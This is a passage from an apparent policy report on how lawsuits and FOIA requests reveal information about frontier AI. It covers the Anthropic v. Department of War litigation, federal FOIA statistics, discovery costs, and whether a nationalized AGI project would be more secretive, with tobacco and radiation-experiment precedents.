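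These declarations contradicted Michael's memo, and the government did not dispute them. The public file shows how the government's stated concern then changed. Michael said on March 17 that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. By March 24, Michael mentioned only the risk from updated models, and the government later told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

Lin also accepted evidence from outside the record. She ruled that the usual limit to the record does not apply to constitutional claims, and that signs of pretext justified going beyond it on the other claims. This evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, which said "I think we are very close here" about a new contract. Anthropic already had this email, but if Michael had written the same thing to Hegseth, the company would probably have needed discovery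 to find it.

Anthropic chose what to put in its declarations and had a strong incentive to present its technology as safe and outside its control. But the government could have submitted contrary evidence and did not, so the declarations' technical account is fairly reliable on the points that mattered to the case.

### What stayed secret

The filings revealed much less about what the military did with Claude. The Pentagon began using it in 2024 "in connection with various military operations," according to the appeals court, as quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court documents do not identify the operations. Intelligence and defense agencies got access in November 2024 through Palantir, a defense software company, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

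As part of the government's case, Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation while talking to a military software vendor. The government named neither the executive nor the operation, and the record does not show whether the concern was about reliability, legality or morality. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

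The military's prompts and its own test results for Claude also appear to be missing from the public file. Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious changes, but the government never claimed the audit found any.

The government does not appear to have used the state secrets privilege to protect any of this. The docket list in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which runs to August 26, shows no filing marked sealed or classified in the Washington case. The government probably did not need the privilege, because the dispute was about why officials had punished a company and neither side had to describe a military operation in detail.

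The government also had a reason to file the Michael memo, since it could hardly defend the designation without the only document that explained it. If an injured person had instead sued over a mistake by Claude, the government's best strategy would have been to reveal nothing and ask the judge to dismiss the case.

### Two courts, two results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and violated section 3252. A week later, Michael said the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force.

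On September 25, the Washington appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Section 3252 defines the risk in terms of what an "adversary" may do to a military system, while the other law refers to "any person". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a company can be a risk even without hostile intent, focusing on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deceptive sabotage.

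| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |
| Designation | Canceled | In force |
| Next step | The government's appeal of Lin's earlier, temporary order was pending in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

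Wording does not fully explain the different outcomes, because the appeals court also rejected the constitutional claims that Lin had accepted, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The majority gave the Pentagon more deference on national security. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August judgment too.

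The appeals court's reading of the supply-chain law could also reduce what future lawsuits reveal. If a company's intentions do not matter, the government can justify a designation by citing the contract terms it dislikes, and needs to file less evidence about whether it really fears sabotage. A company could still seek evidence of officials' motives by claiming retaliation, but it would have to persuade a judge to look past the government's national security explanation.

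Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November.

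## How long each route takes, what it costs and who can use it

Anthropic sued the Pentagon six days after being designated a supply-chain risk. It could act that quickly because it had lawyers, money and an obvious injury. Most people who want documents about AI lack all three, so they have to start with a FOIA request.

### Federal requests in fiscal year 2025

The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) has the latest government-wide figures, which cover the year to September 30, 2025. Agencies received 1,707,197 requests and closed 1,635,055, both records. The backlog of overdue requests grew by 27 percent to 339,671. Agencies took an average of 49 working days to answer a "simple" request, up from 23 in 2015. They closed more than half of "complex" requests, which involve many records or several offices, within 40 working days, but about 2 percent took more than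 400.

The Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests, many of them from people who wanted their own immigration files. These requests skew the averages and explain which exemptions agencies cite most. Two privacy exemptions, 6 and 7(C), made up 61 percent of all citations, and the exemption for law enforcement techniques, 7(E), another 23 percent. Exemptions 1, 4 and 5 together made up only 7 percent, but someone who asks for a model's test results should still expect agencies to cite them.

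Staff cuts probably made the delays worse. Full-time FOIA staff at 25 large agencies fell by 16 percent in a year, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), which mediates disputes between requesters and agencies. The Commerce Department, which holds many of the government's records on frontier models, lost a quarter of its FOIA staff, and its backlog grew by 40 percent. But requests have also risen faster than agencies can answer them. The government-wide backlog had already grown by a third in 2024, when agencies had more FOIA staff than in any other year of the past decade.

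### What the official categories hide

According to the Justice Department's summary, agencies released all or some of the requested records in 94 percent of the cases they decided on the merits. But they decided only half of all requests that way and closed the rest for procedural reasons, so the success rate across all requests is much lower.

| Outcome | Share of all closed requests | Share of those decided on the merits |
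|---|---|---|
| Agency released everything | 9.5% | 18.9% |
| Agency released part | 37.7% | 74.8% |
| Agency withheld everything under exemptions | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Agency found no records | 29.7% | – |
| Agency closed the request for another reason | 19.8% | – |

Full releases fell from 16 percent of closed requests in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024, the lowest share on record at the time, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*.

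"Partial release" is the least informative category, because a document with only one readable sentence qualifies. The White House science office's 132 almost entirely blacked-out pages on the model-review framework would count the same as 132 pages with one phone number removed. The government-wide figures do not show how much of each document agencies withheld.

Closed requests also include requests that people gave up on. The Education Department counted 3,916 requests as processed in 2025, but requesters had withdrawn 1,508 of them, according to Blutstein in *FOIA News* (2026). An agency can encourage people to give up. In August 2025 the Energy Department announced that it would close every request filed before October 2024 unless the requester emailed to keep it open, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA*.

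"No records" can mean that nothing exists, that the agency searched in the wrong place, or that an official never saved the chatbot prompt someone asked for. Glomar responses, in which an agency refuses to say whether it holds records, have no category of their own. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, gave 149 full and seven partial Glomar responses in 2025, according to its *2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026). The CIA (2025) does not track how many it gives. Nobody outside government can therefore work out how often intelligence agencies respond this way to requests about AI.

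### Defense and intelligence agencies

The Department of War's *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* gives separate figures for each part of the Pentagon. The department says it released information in 91 percent of the cases where it found documents, but the Army and Navy handled most of those cases, and the NSA's record is very different.

| Body | Requests decided on the merits | Released in full | Released in part | Withheld in full | Complex requests that took over 400 working days |
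|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole federal government | 824,767 | 19% | 75% | 6% | 2% |
| Whole Pentagon | 36,520 | 32% | 58% | 9% | 14% |
| Defense secretary's office and Joint Staff | 1,111 | 25% | 65% | 10% | 27% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 270 | 16% | 69% | 15% | 61% |
| Cyber Command | 20 | 25% | 40% | 35% | 72% |
| NSA | 1,082 | 3% | 31% | 67% | 49% |

The NSA withheld everything in two thirds of the requests it decided on the merits, about ten times the government-wide rate. Almost half of its complex requests took more than 400 working days, or over a year and a half. The defense secretary's office is more forthcoming and includes the office that signed the contracts with four AI companies, so a requester has a better chance of seeing a contract than an NSA test result.

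The Pentagon's report gives the NSA's median time for complex requests as 927 working days, but its breakdown shows that the agency closed just over half of them within 400. These can't both be right, and the report contains several other apparent typing errors. None of its figures separates requests about AI from the rest.

The CIA has published less. *CIA's requests ballooned in FY 2024* (Blutstein, 2025) reports that the agency received 4,087 requests in fiscal year 2024, ended the year with a backlog of 4,879, and took a median of 688 days to decide an appeal. The CIA and the NSA rarely grant requests for expedited processing. The CIA rejected 105 of 106 that year, and the NSA rejected 39 of 40 in 2025.

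The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) already had a backlog of overdue requests before Protect Democracy asked it for the framework. In the first three months of 2026 it received 14 requests, closed 65 and still had 239 overdue (ONCD, 2026). At that pace, clearing them would have taken most of a year even with no new requests.

### How often lawsuits reach trial

Very few lawsuits produce a public trial like Musk's. The law professor Marc Galanter found in *The Vanishing Trial* (2004) that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5 percent in 1962 to 1.8 percent in 2002. In recent years it has been below 1 percent.

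The share of suits that reach trial varies with the type of case. U.S. Courts' *Table C-4* for the year to September 2025 shows that 3.6 percent of 894 motor-vehicle injury suits reached trial, compared with 0.6 percent of real property suits. Both figures appear to cover only suits involving the federal government. Mass lawsuits also lower the overall rate, because thousands of claims about one product can end together without a trial. U.S. Courts' *Table C* shows that courts closed about 104,000 more civil cases than they received that year, possibly because of such mass closures.

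Few cases reach trial, but the others can still make evidence public. In Musk's case, for example, the main evidence became public three months before the trial. Court statistics do not record how many documents each case made public, so there is no figure for lawsuits comparable to FOIA's release rates.

The median case that reaches trial has recently taken around three years. Musk's expedited trial began less than 21 months after he filed in federal court. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the parties were still asking for summary judgment in September 2026.

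### What discovery costs

Estimates of discovery costs differ enormously because researchers have studied different kinds of cases.

Emery Lee and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed lawyers in federal civil cases that ended in late 2008. Their *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (2009) found that the median total cost of a case with some discovery was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. Discovery typically made up about a fifth to a quarter of that. The sample was broad, but it left out types of cases that rarely involve discovery, and the costs were the lawyers' own estimates.

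For *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the RAND Corporation collected data on 57 much larger disputes from eight very large companies. They found a median cost of $1.8 million for producing electronic documents. Lawyers' review of the documents accounted for 73 percent of the spending. The companies volunteered, so their cases may not be typical even of big business. AI tools have probably made review cheaper since then.

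AI companies' major cases are much closer to RAND's sample. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on generative AI litigation in 2024, including discovery and all other legal work on the subject. By comparison, the federal government reported spending $50.7 million on FOIA litigation in fiscal year 2025.

A third survey suggests that the public sees little of this material. *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), by three business groups, reports that in large cases that went to trial in 2008, companies handed over an average of 4,980,441 pages, of which only 4,772, or about one in a thousand, became marked exhibits. The ratio is unreliable because the groups were campaigning for narrower discovery and few companies answered. But even if it were ten times higher, 99 percent of the pages would not have become exhibits.

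### Timelines from four AI cases

| Documents | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework for reviewing models | FOIA request, August 7, 2026 | Refusal to release any of 30 records, October 30, 2026 | 84 days |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies | Signing, July 2025 | Publication, about September 2026 | About 14 months |
| Project Maven files | FOIA request, March 2018 | First court ruling on secrecy, September 2024 | 6½ years |
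| Evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI* | First lawsuit, February 2024 | Main unsealing, January 2026 | About 23 months |

The fastest of the four cases ended in a refusal, which Protect Democracy got only after suing. The Pentagon figure of 14 months starts from the signing of the contracts, so the FOIA process itself took less time. The figure for Musk's case starts from his first suit, which he dropped, and the unsealing came only 17 months after his second.

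A reader may care more about how old the information was when it came out. The information in the Pentagon contracts was newer on release than the information from the lawsuit. The depositions about Sam Altman's firing became public about 26 months after he was fired.

These four cases show that either route can take longer than the few months between one frontier model and the next, but not how long a typical request or lawsuit takes or which route is faster. Only one of them is a private lawsuit, and its plaintiff was the richest person in the world. The cases are also well known because journalists followed them, whereas a request that an agency ignores or a suit that settles before discovery leaves little trace.

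### Who can start, and who can afford to continue

Anyone can file a FOIA request, and most requesters pay little or nothing. Agencies spent about $661 million on FOIA in 2025 and collected $2.5 million in fees, so taxpayers cover nearly all the cost.

Enforcing a request is harder. Requesters can ask the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS) to mediate, but it cannot order an agency to release anything. It handled 6,061 cases in fiscal year 2025 and closed 99 percent within 90 days (OGIS, 2026). Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told NOTUS that suing is the only realistic way to get sensitive records, and that this makes FOIA "inherently antidemocratic".

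The court's filing fee was $405 in a 2025 case, *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Department of Justice*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Lawyers cost far more. In one recent FOIA case described by FOIA Advisor, a lawyer valued the work at $50,000 in settlement talks, then asked the court for more than twice that. The judge awarded nothing because the billing records were so unreliable. The case is therefore poor evidence of what a suit should cost, but it shows that a requester cannot count on recovering legal fees.

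More people are suing anyway. NOTUS found more than 1,000 FOIA suits in roughly the first 15 months of President Trump's second term, compared with 591 in the same period of Joe Biden's presidency. The increase is probably real, but the comparison may exaggerate it. Law Street Media's *Analytics Reveal Freedom of Information Act Litigation Over a Decade* (2025) counted about 7,000 suits over ten years and noted that 2021, Biden's first year, was unusually quiet. Even at the recent pace, people file only about one suit for every 2,000 requests.

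A few organizations bring many of the FOIA suits. Judicial Watch, a conservative group, says a Syracuse University study from Trump's first term found that the group had filed a fifth of all nonprofits' FOIA suits since 2001. The AI cases also depended on organizations with lawyers, such as Protect Democracy and the nonprofit that helped The Intercept. But none of these requesters had to show an injury, so they could choose a subject because it mattered to the public.

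To get discovery from an AI company, a plaintiff needs a legal injury and a way to pay for the case. Many individuals can afford to sue large companies because lawyers may work for a share of the winnings, but lawyers will take that risk only if the winnings could be large. Copyright damages can be large, so authors can attract lawyers for a long lawsuit over training data. Someone who only wants to read an unpublished test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has no comparable claim.

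## Would a government AI project reveal less than private companies do?

If a new federal agency took over frontier AI development, anyone could request its records of testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but the agency could probably refuse to release them. The public would also lose whatever future lawsuits against private developers might have revealed.

People in Washington often compare AI development to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

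Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a program in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between AI developers, cloud providers and the government, and did not think the government had to buy the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept contracts. The government might also control the supply of computing power so tightly that nobody else could train a frontier model.

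Others think a single project is a bad idea. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control in general. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the government can protect national secrets without nationalizing an industry.

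Some supporters of government control have reasons other than a race with China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that the government should take a dangerous technology away from "oligarchs". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favors a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, on the assumption that whoever builds AGI first might end up governing the world.

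These writers mostly disagree about safety, espionage and power. The argument that a government project would also reduce public knowledge has five premises:

1. The project would be largely classified.
2. Courts would let the government withhold its records.
3. Private developers would otherwise have kept facing lawsuits that reach important files.
4. Those files would have become public.
5. No other source of information would make up the loss.

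If all five are true, the public would gain a right to request records but could rarely use it, and would lose lawsuits that sometimes bring information to light.

### Premise 1: the project would be largely classified

Most supporters of a national project want it for reasons that also call for secrecy. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies cannot stop China from stealing their models. He expects researchers on a national project to face "extreme vetting" and constant monitoring, and to work in a SCIF, a facility designed to protect classified information. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case, claiming that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Officials who took over AI development to stop espionage would probably classify its methods and test results.

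A takeover would also remove a legal obstacle to secrecy, because officials cannot classify tests that a company runs for itself but could classify tests run by a government project.

The government does plenty of research in the open. NASA ran the Moon program largely in public, and national laboratories publish thousands of scientific papers. An AI project would have more reason for secrecy, because a stolen copy of a model's weights is a working model, whereas a foreign government could not build a Moon rocket just by reading about one. A project designed mainly for public ownership, as Ackerman (2026) wants, might have less reason for secrecy. But Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* describes AI as already "embedding itself within the Security State", so even that project would probably inherit military and intelligence work.

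Current military AI shows that a government project would not keep everything secret. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon keeps its AI inventories secret and that its intelligence bodies may classify some or all of their AI spending. But unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. A national AI project would probably publish some contracts, budget figures and general policies. The case that it would reveal less than private companies do is much stronger for test results, training methods and security incidents.

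### Premise 2: courts would let the government withhold its records

Judges usually defer to agencies on national security, but they sometimes reject a poor explanation, as Judge Timothy Kelly did in the Project Maven case. They could also ask outside experts about a disputed AI test.

A national project would make independent experts harder to find. Today, people who understand frontier models work for several competing companies. Under a single project, many of them would work for the government or hold security clearances that limit what they can say. As Forethought points out, fewer outsiders would have both the technical knowledge and the incentive to expose malpractice.

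Reading the records may not be enough either. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls national security AI a "double black box" because government secrecy hides the system from outsiders, and even insiders may not understand how it reaches its results. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks 2025) is mainly about who can hold the executive branch accountable for such systems, but the same problem would affect a FOIA case. A judge who read that a model had failed 3 percent of its control tests might not be able to tell whether the number was alarming or whether releasing it would help an adversary.

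Even a specialist court might not ask the right questions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and regularly sees classified evidence. Deeks expects it to ask for the training data and error rates of AI systems used in surveillance applications, but Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, is not sure it would unless Congress required it to.

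This premise is therefore strong for technical records. It is weaker for a project's procedures and legal authority, which judges can understand without help.

### Premise 3: private developers would keep facing revealing lawsuits

Newspapers, authors, families, states and nonprofits are suing AI developers. If the government took over development, sovereign immunity would block many such suits, and the state secrets privilege could end others. People could still sue over what the companies had done before the takeover, but the files from that period would become less relevant with every new model.

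Suits against private developers may not continue to reveal much. *Musk v. OpenAI* made thousands of pages public because a billionaire fell out with his co-founders and refused to settle. No major lawsuit appears to have made public an unpublished test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Congress could also block many of these suits without nationalizing anything. In 2005 it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes others commit with their products.

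But the suits most likely to obtain safety files are those brought by state attorneys general and injured users, who need a company's test results to show what it knew about its product's dangers. These suits don't depend on a quarrel between founders. As more people rely on AI systems for more serious tasks, there will probably be more injuries to sue over. The premise is plausible, though it is a prediction about lawsuits that have barely started.

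### Premise 4: the files would become public

The weakest premise is that lawsuit discovery makes private companies' files public. Even when plaintiffs obtain important files, protective orders keep most of them private, and many cases settle before trial. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a dangerous model might accept a large payment and return the documents.

State governments are more likely to insist on publication because they can make it a condition of settling. Minnesota did this with the tobacco companies in 1998. In 2021 the consulting firm McKinsey agreed to publish internal documents about its work for opioid makers as part of a settlement with most US states. Florida and eight other states are now suing OpenAI, and any of them could demand the same. They don't have to, though, and OpenAI could offer more money to keep its files private.

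### Premise 5: nothing else would make up the loss

The public also learns about frontier AI from sources other than lawsuits and FOIA requests. A government project would weaken several of these sources but add some that private companies do not have.

| Source | Who sees it now | Under a government project |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety reports | The public | Would continue only if officials chose to publish them |
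| State AI laws | The public sees safety frameworks; officials see incident reports | Probably would not bind the project |
| Securities filings | The public, for publicly traded companies | Would continue for contractors, without classified details |
| Leaks and former employees | The public, unpredictably | Could bring criminal charges |
| Congressional committees | Members and staff; the public if a committee publishes | Would have more direct responsibility |
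| Inspectors general | Agency heads and Congress; the public for many unclassified reports | Could examine the project's own files |
| Declassification | The public, often after decades | Would apply to many more records |

Company safety reports are the most useful public source for current models, because developers usually publish them at release. A company chooses most of what goes into its report, but competition gives it some reason to publish. Forethought notes that rival developers may release safety research to look more responsible, and may also examine each other's systems. A single government project would have no domestic rivals to give it that incentive or find its mistakes.

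State laws would probably stop applying to the most important work. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility performing a federal function, even one run by a contractor, unless Congress clearly allows it. California could therefore struggle to enforce its reporting rules at a federal AI laboratory. The public would mainly lose the published safety frameworks, since California already keeps incident reports confidential.

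Losing securities filings would matter less. They tell investors about revenue, spending and major risks, but they seldom contain detailed safety test results. Federal rules also prohibit companies from putting classified information in them.

Leaking would be much riskier in a government project. Employees who leak a company's documents may lose their jobs and face a lawsuit, while those who leak classified information can go to prison. Even after they leave, employees who held clearances often have to let the government review their writing before they publish it.

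A government project would have overseers with access to its secrets, such as congressional committees that could question its director and refuse to fund it. But Deeks warns that lawmakers may not know which incidents to investigate, and may not want to investigate if both parties think AI is essential to competing with China. She proposes a joint congressional committee on AI and reporting duties like those for covert operations. Patel doubts that these duties would easily fit AI, because a military AI system may run constantly and produce huge numbers of results, while a covert operation is a distinct event.

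What overseers learn may also take years to reach the public. The CIA began its harsh interrogation program in 2002. Its inspector general finished a critical review in 2004, but the public got a reasonably full version only in 2009, after the ACLU sued under FOIA. The Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its own investigation in December 2014. The full report, of more than 6,000 pages, remains classified, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2016 that it belongs to Congress and so isn't subject to FOIA.

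Declassification can be quicker when Congress requires it. Patel gives the example of the law requiring the government to review the surveillance court's important legal opinions for release. The published versions are usually redacted, but the public has learned from them how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. She suggests similar reviews for national security AI, or unclassified summaries of agencies' AI inventories. An October 2024 presidential memorandum required annual inventories of high-impact systems but did not require agencies to publish them.

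Under current law, officials would learn much more from the new sources than the public would. A well-designed statute could change this, so the fifth premise is probably true of a project set up in a hurry, but not necessarily of every project.

### The tobacco documents

The tobacco industry provides the best evidence of what lawsuits can reveal about private companies and how long that can take. Smokers first sued in 1954, but Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, writes that the companies handed over almost no internal documents until the 1980s. Roberta Walburn represented Minnesota, which sued the industry with the insurer Blue Cross in August 1994. That case produced about 35 million pages in four years.

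Some of the documents would have mattered much earlier. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) describes a 1953 survey by a scientist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, which found that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists visited American tobacco companies and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Jurors in a 1960 trial saw neither document and ruled for the industry. The judge was satisfied that they did so because the smoker had failed to prove what caused his cancer.

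The tobacco companies avoided disclosure partly by making discovery expensive. According to Ciresi and colleagues, they resisted even basic requests and obtained confidentiality orders that stopped one smoker's lawyers from sharing documents with another's. When Minnesota asked for documents about "smoking and health", the companies' lawyers said they did not understand the phrase. Walburn says the companies also directed scientific research through lawyers so that they could call it privileged.

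Minnesota could afford to keep litigating. It spent 16 months getting the companies' document indexes, which helped its lawyers find the most important files. Near the end of the trial, it also obtained about 40,000 documents that the companies had claimed were privileged. Judges found that many contained scientific material rather than legal advice, and that others fell under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud.

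The first large release of the tobacco industry's secret documents was a leak. In 1994 someone sent a few thousand pages from Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The company sued to remove them from the university's library and lost, according to the UCSF Library. But today's huge archive came mainly from litigation. Minnesota's 1998 settlement opened the companies' documents to the public, a settlement with 46 other states required the companies to put documents online, and a 2006 ruling in a federal racketeering case extended that requirement to 2021.

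*Tobacco documents* (2021) reports that by September 2021 the collection had grown to more than 92 million pages and that researchers, journalists and officials had used it in 1,033 publications. It is still incomplete. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* found that the companies were still withholding some key documents as privileged or confidential. *Open doorway to truth*, a review of the Minnesota case's legacy, found no comparable collection.

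Japan Tobacco, whose largest shareholder is the Japanese government, has faced far fewer lawsuits than British American Tobacco. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* counted 24 lawsuits related to Japan Tobacco by May 2008, compared with 3,329 against British American Tobacco by the end of 2007. Japan Tobacco was also outside the 1998 settlement with the 46 states, so it did not have to publish its files. Its secrecy is consistent with the argument against nationalization, but does not prove that state ownership was the cause, since the company also did much of its business under a different legal system.

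### The Manhattan Project and the radiation experiments

The government kept the Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress and, as Aschenbrenner notes, even from the vice president. It revealed the project's existence in August 1945, after dropping an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Within a week it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the science and organization behind the bomb. The public learned of the project less than four years after the full-scale effort began, but the government decided which other details to release.

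The Manhattan Project did not tell the public that doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium. In 1944 the project contracted with three universities to study patients injected with radioactive substances without their consent, according to the American Institute of Physics. Officials wanted to use the results to set safety standards for nuclear workers.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton created in 1994, found out why the injections had stayed secret. In December 1946 a medical official recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because the rules did not require him to protect anything in it. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* explains that the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) overruled him. One of the AEC's declassification officers warned that publication could lead to a "devastating lawsuit".

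Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used secrecy as a matter of policy to prevent lawsuits that might have brought out the facts about human experiments. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 AEC memo that told staff to classify documents about the experiments if they might harm public opinion or "result in legal suits". The current executive order on classification forbids this, but a requester who suspects it still has to persuade a judge without seeing the document.

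The story came out in pieces. A later report on the plutonium injections was unavailable to the public until 1971. Puchalla (1994), in *Radiation Redux*, traces what happened next:

- In 1976 a small newsletter reported the injections after its editor found a reference to them in a government-funded study.
- In 1981 *Mother Jones* magazine revealed other radiation experiments on cancer patients. Its reporter had used FOIA requests to get thousands of pages.
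- In 1986 Representative Edward Markey published a report on 31 experiments involving nearly 700 people. Most major newspapers gave it little space or ignored it.
- In 1989 Eileen Welsome, a reporter in Albuquerque, filed a FOIA request about the plutonium patients and received three short documents. The Energy Department repeatedly delayed or denied later requests.
- In November 1993 Welsome published the stories of five patients. Three weeks later Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary acknowledged the experiments and promised to release more records.

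FOIA helped but was not enough. The government opened its files properly only after a senior official decided to, and the presidential committee, ACHRE, then took until October 1995 to produce a full account. ACHRE also found that a great deal of relevant information was already public but scattered, so secrecy was not the only obstacle.

In December 1949 the US government deliberately released radioactive material from its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for an intelligence experiment known as the Green Run. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, information about it stayed classified until 1986, and officials then declassified the most complete report in stages, partly in response to FOIA requests.

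| Information | Date of events | Public disclosure | Main route | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies' private views on cancer | 1953–1958 | 1990s | Discovery and settlements | About 40 years |
| Existence of the Manhattan Project | From December 1941 | August 1945 | Government announcement | Under 4 years |
| Plutonium injections | 1945–1947 | First press report in 1976; official account in 1993–1995 | Reporting, then a decision by the energy secretary | About 30 to 50 years |
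| Green Run | 1949 | From 1986 | Declassification, partly after FOIA requests | About 37 years |

The worst tobacco documents stayed hidden for about as long as the Green Run did, so these cases do not show that private companies' secrets come out sooner. But lawsuits produced a far larger archive, against the companies' will, while the radiation files opened fully only when the government agreed. The cases therefore support a limited version of the argument, that litigation can eventually force out more than FOIA can, though the public may wait just as long.

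### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Tobacco companies sold much the same product for decades, so a document from 1953 was still useful evidence in 1998. Millions of their customers became ill, which provided a steady supply of plaintiffs. AI developers replace their models within months. If a lawsuit took 40 years to reveal a safety test, the test would be useful to historians but would come to light too late to affect the model's release.

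Tobacco companies denied that smoking caused cancer while their scientists believed that it did, whereas AI developers openly warn that their products could be dangerous. The facts AI developers hide are therefore likely to be more specific, such as how a particular model behaved in a test and who decided to release it anyway. Plaintiffs may find it harder to prove fraud against AI developers, and without that proof they cannot use the exception that opened many of the tobacco companies' legal files.

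The nuclear comparison has different problems. The Manhattan Project was building a weapon that the government would inevitably reveal by using it. An AI project could keep its best model inside a secure building for years and use it for research or hacking without any visible event. But a project that released models to the public would let millions of people find out what those models could do. Gibbons cites experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of such a release.

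FOIA also did not exist or was weak in the early decades of the radiation secrets. A government AI project would face requests from its first day. But Welsome's requests failed well after Congress strengthened the law in 1974, so the stronger law would shorten the delay only if agencies and courts applied it more generously.

### What a government project could reveal that companies don't

One argument for a government project is that FOIA requests, unlike lawsuits, do not require an injured plaintiff, so a journalist can investigate a danger before it harms anyone. This is an advantage over litigation for risks that might cause enormous damage the first time they happen. However, the journalist still has to overcome FOIA's exemptions, which are strongest for this kind of danger.

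A second advantage is that federal law requires agencies to preserve important records. A private company can usually delete its internal messages unless it has a specific legal duty to keep them or expects a lawsuit. In a note released through tobacco litigation, a Philip Morris research official asked for sensitive letters to be sent to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy". An AI agency's staff would break the law if they treated federal records this way.

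The radiation experiments show both the value and the limits of this duty. ACHRE's *The Records of Our Past* says that nobody could have told the story if the government had not kept records. But the committee found large gaps. The CIA had destroyed most of its files on the MKULTRA experiments in 1973, on its director's orders, and the AEC's intelligence files were subject to purges as late as 1989. Most of the missing records had probably been lost through routine disposal, which the law permits. Some of the lists of destroyed documents were also missing.

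The third advantage is that classification is supposed to end, whereas no comparable rule forces OpenAI to open its archives after a set time. Under the executive order in force, an official who classifies a document must set a date for declassifying it, normally no more than 25 years away. Historically valuable records are declassified automatically at 25 years unless an exception applies. Anyone can also ask an agency to review a particular document sooner.

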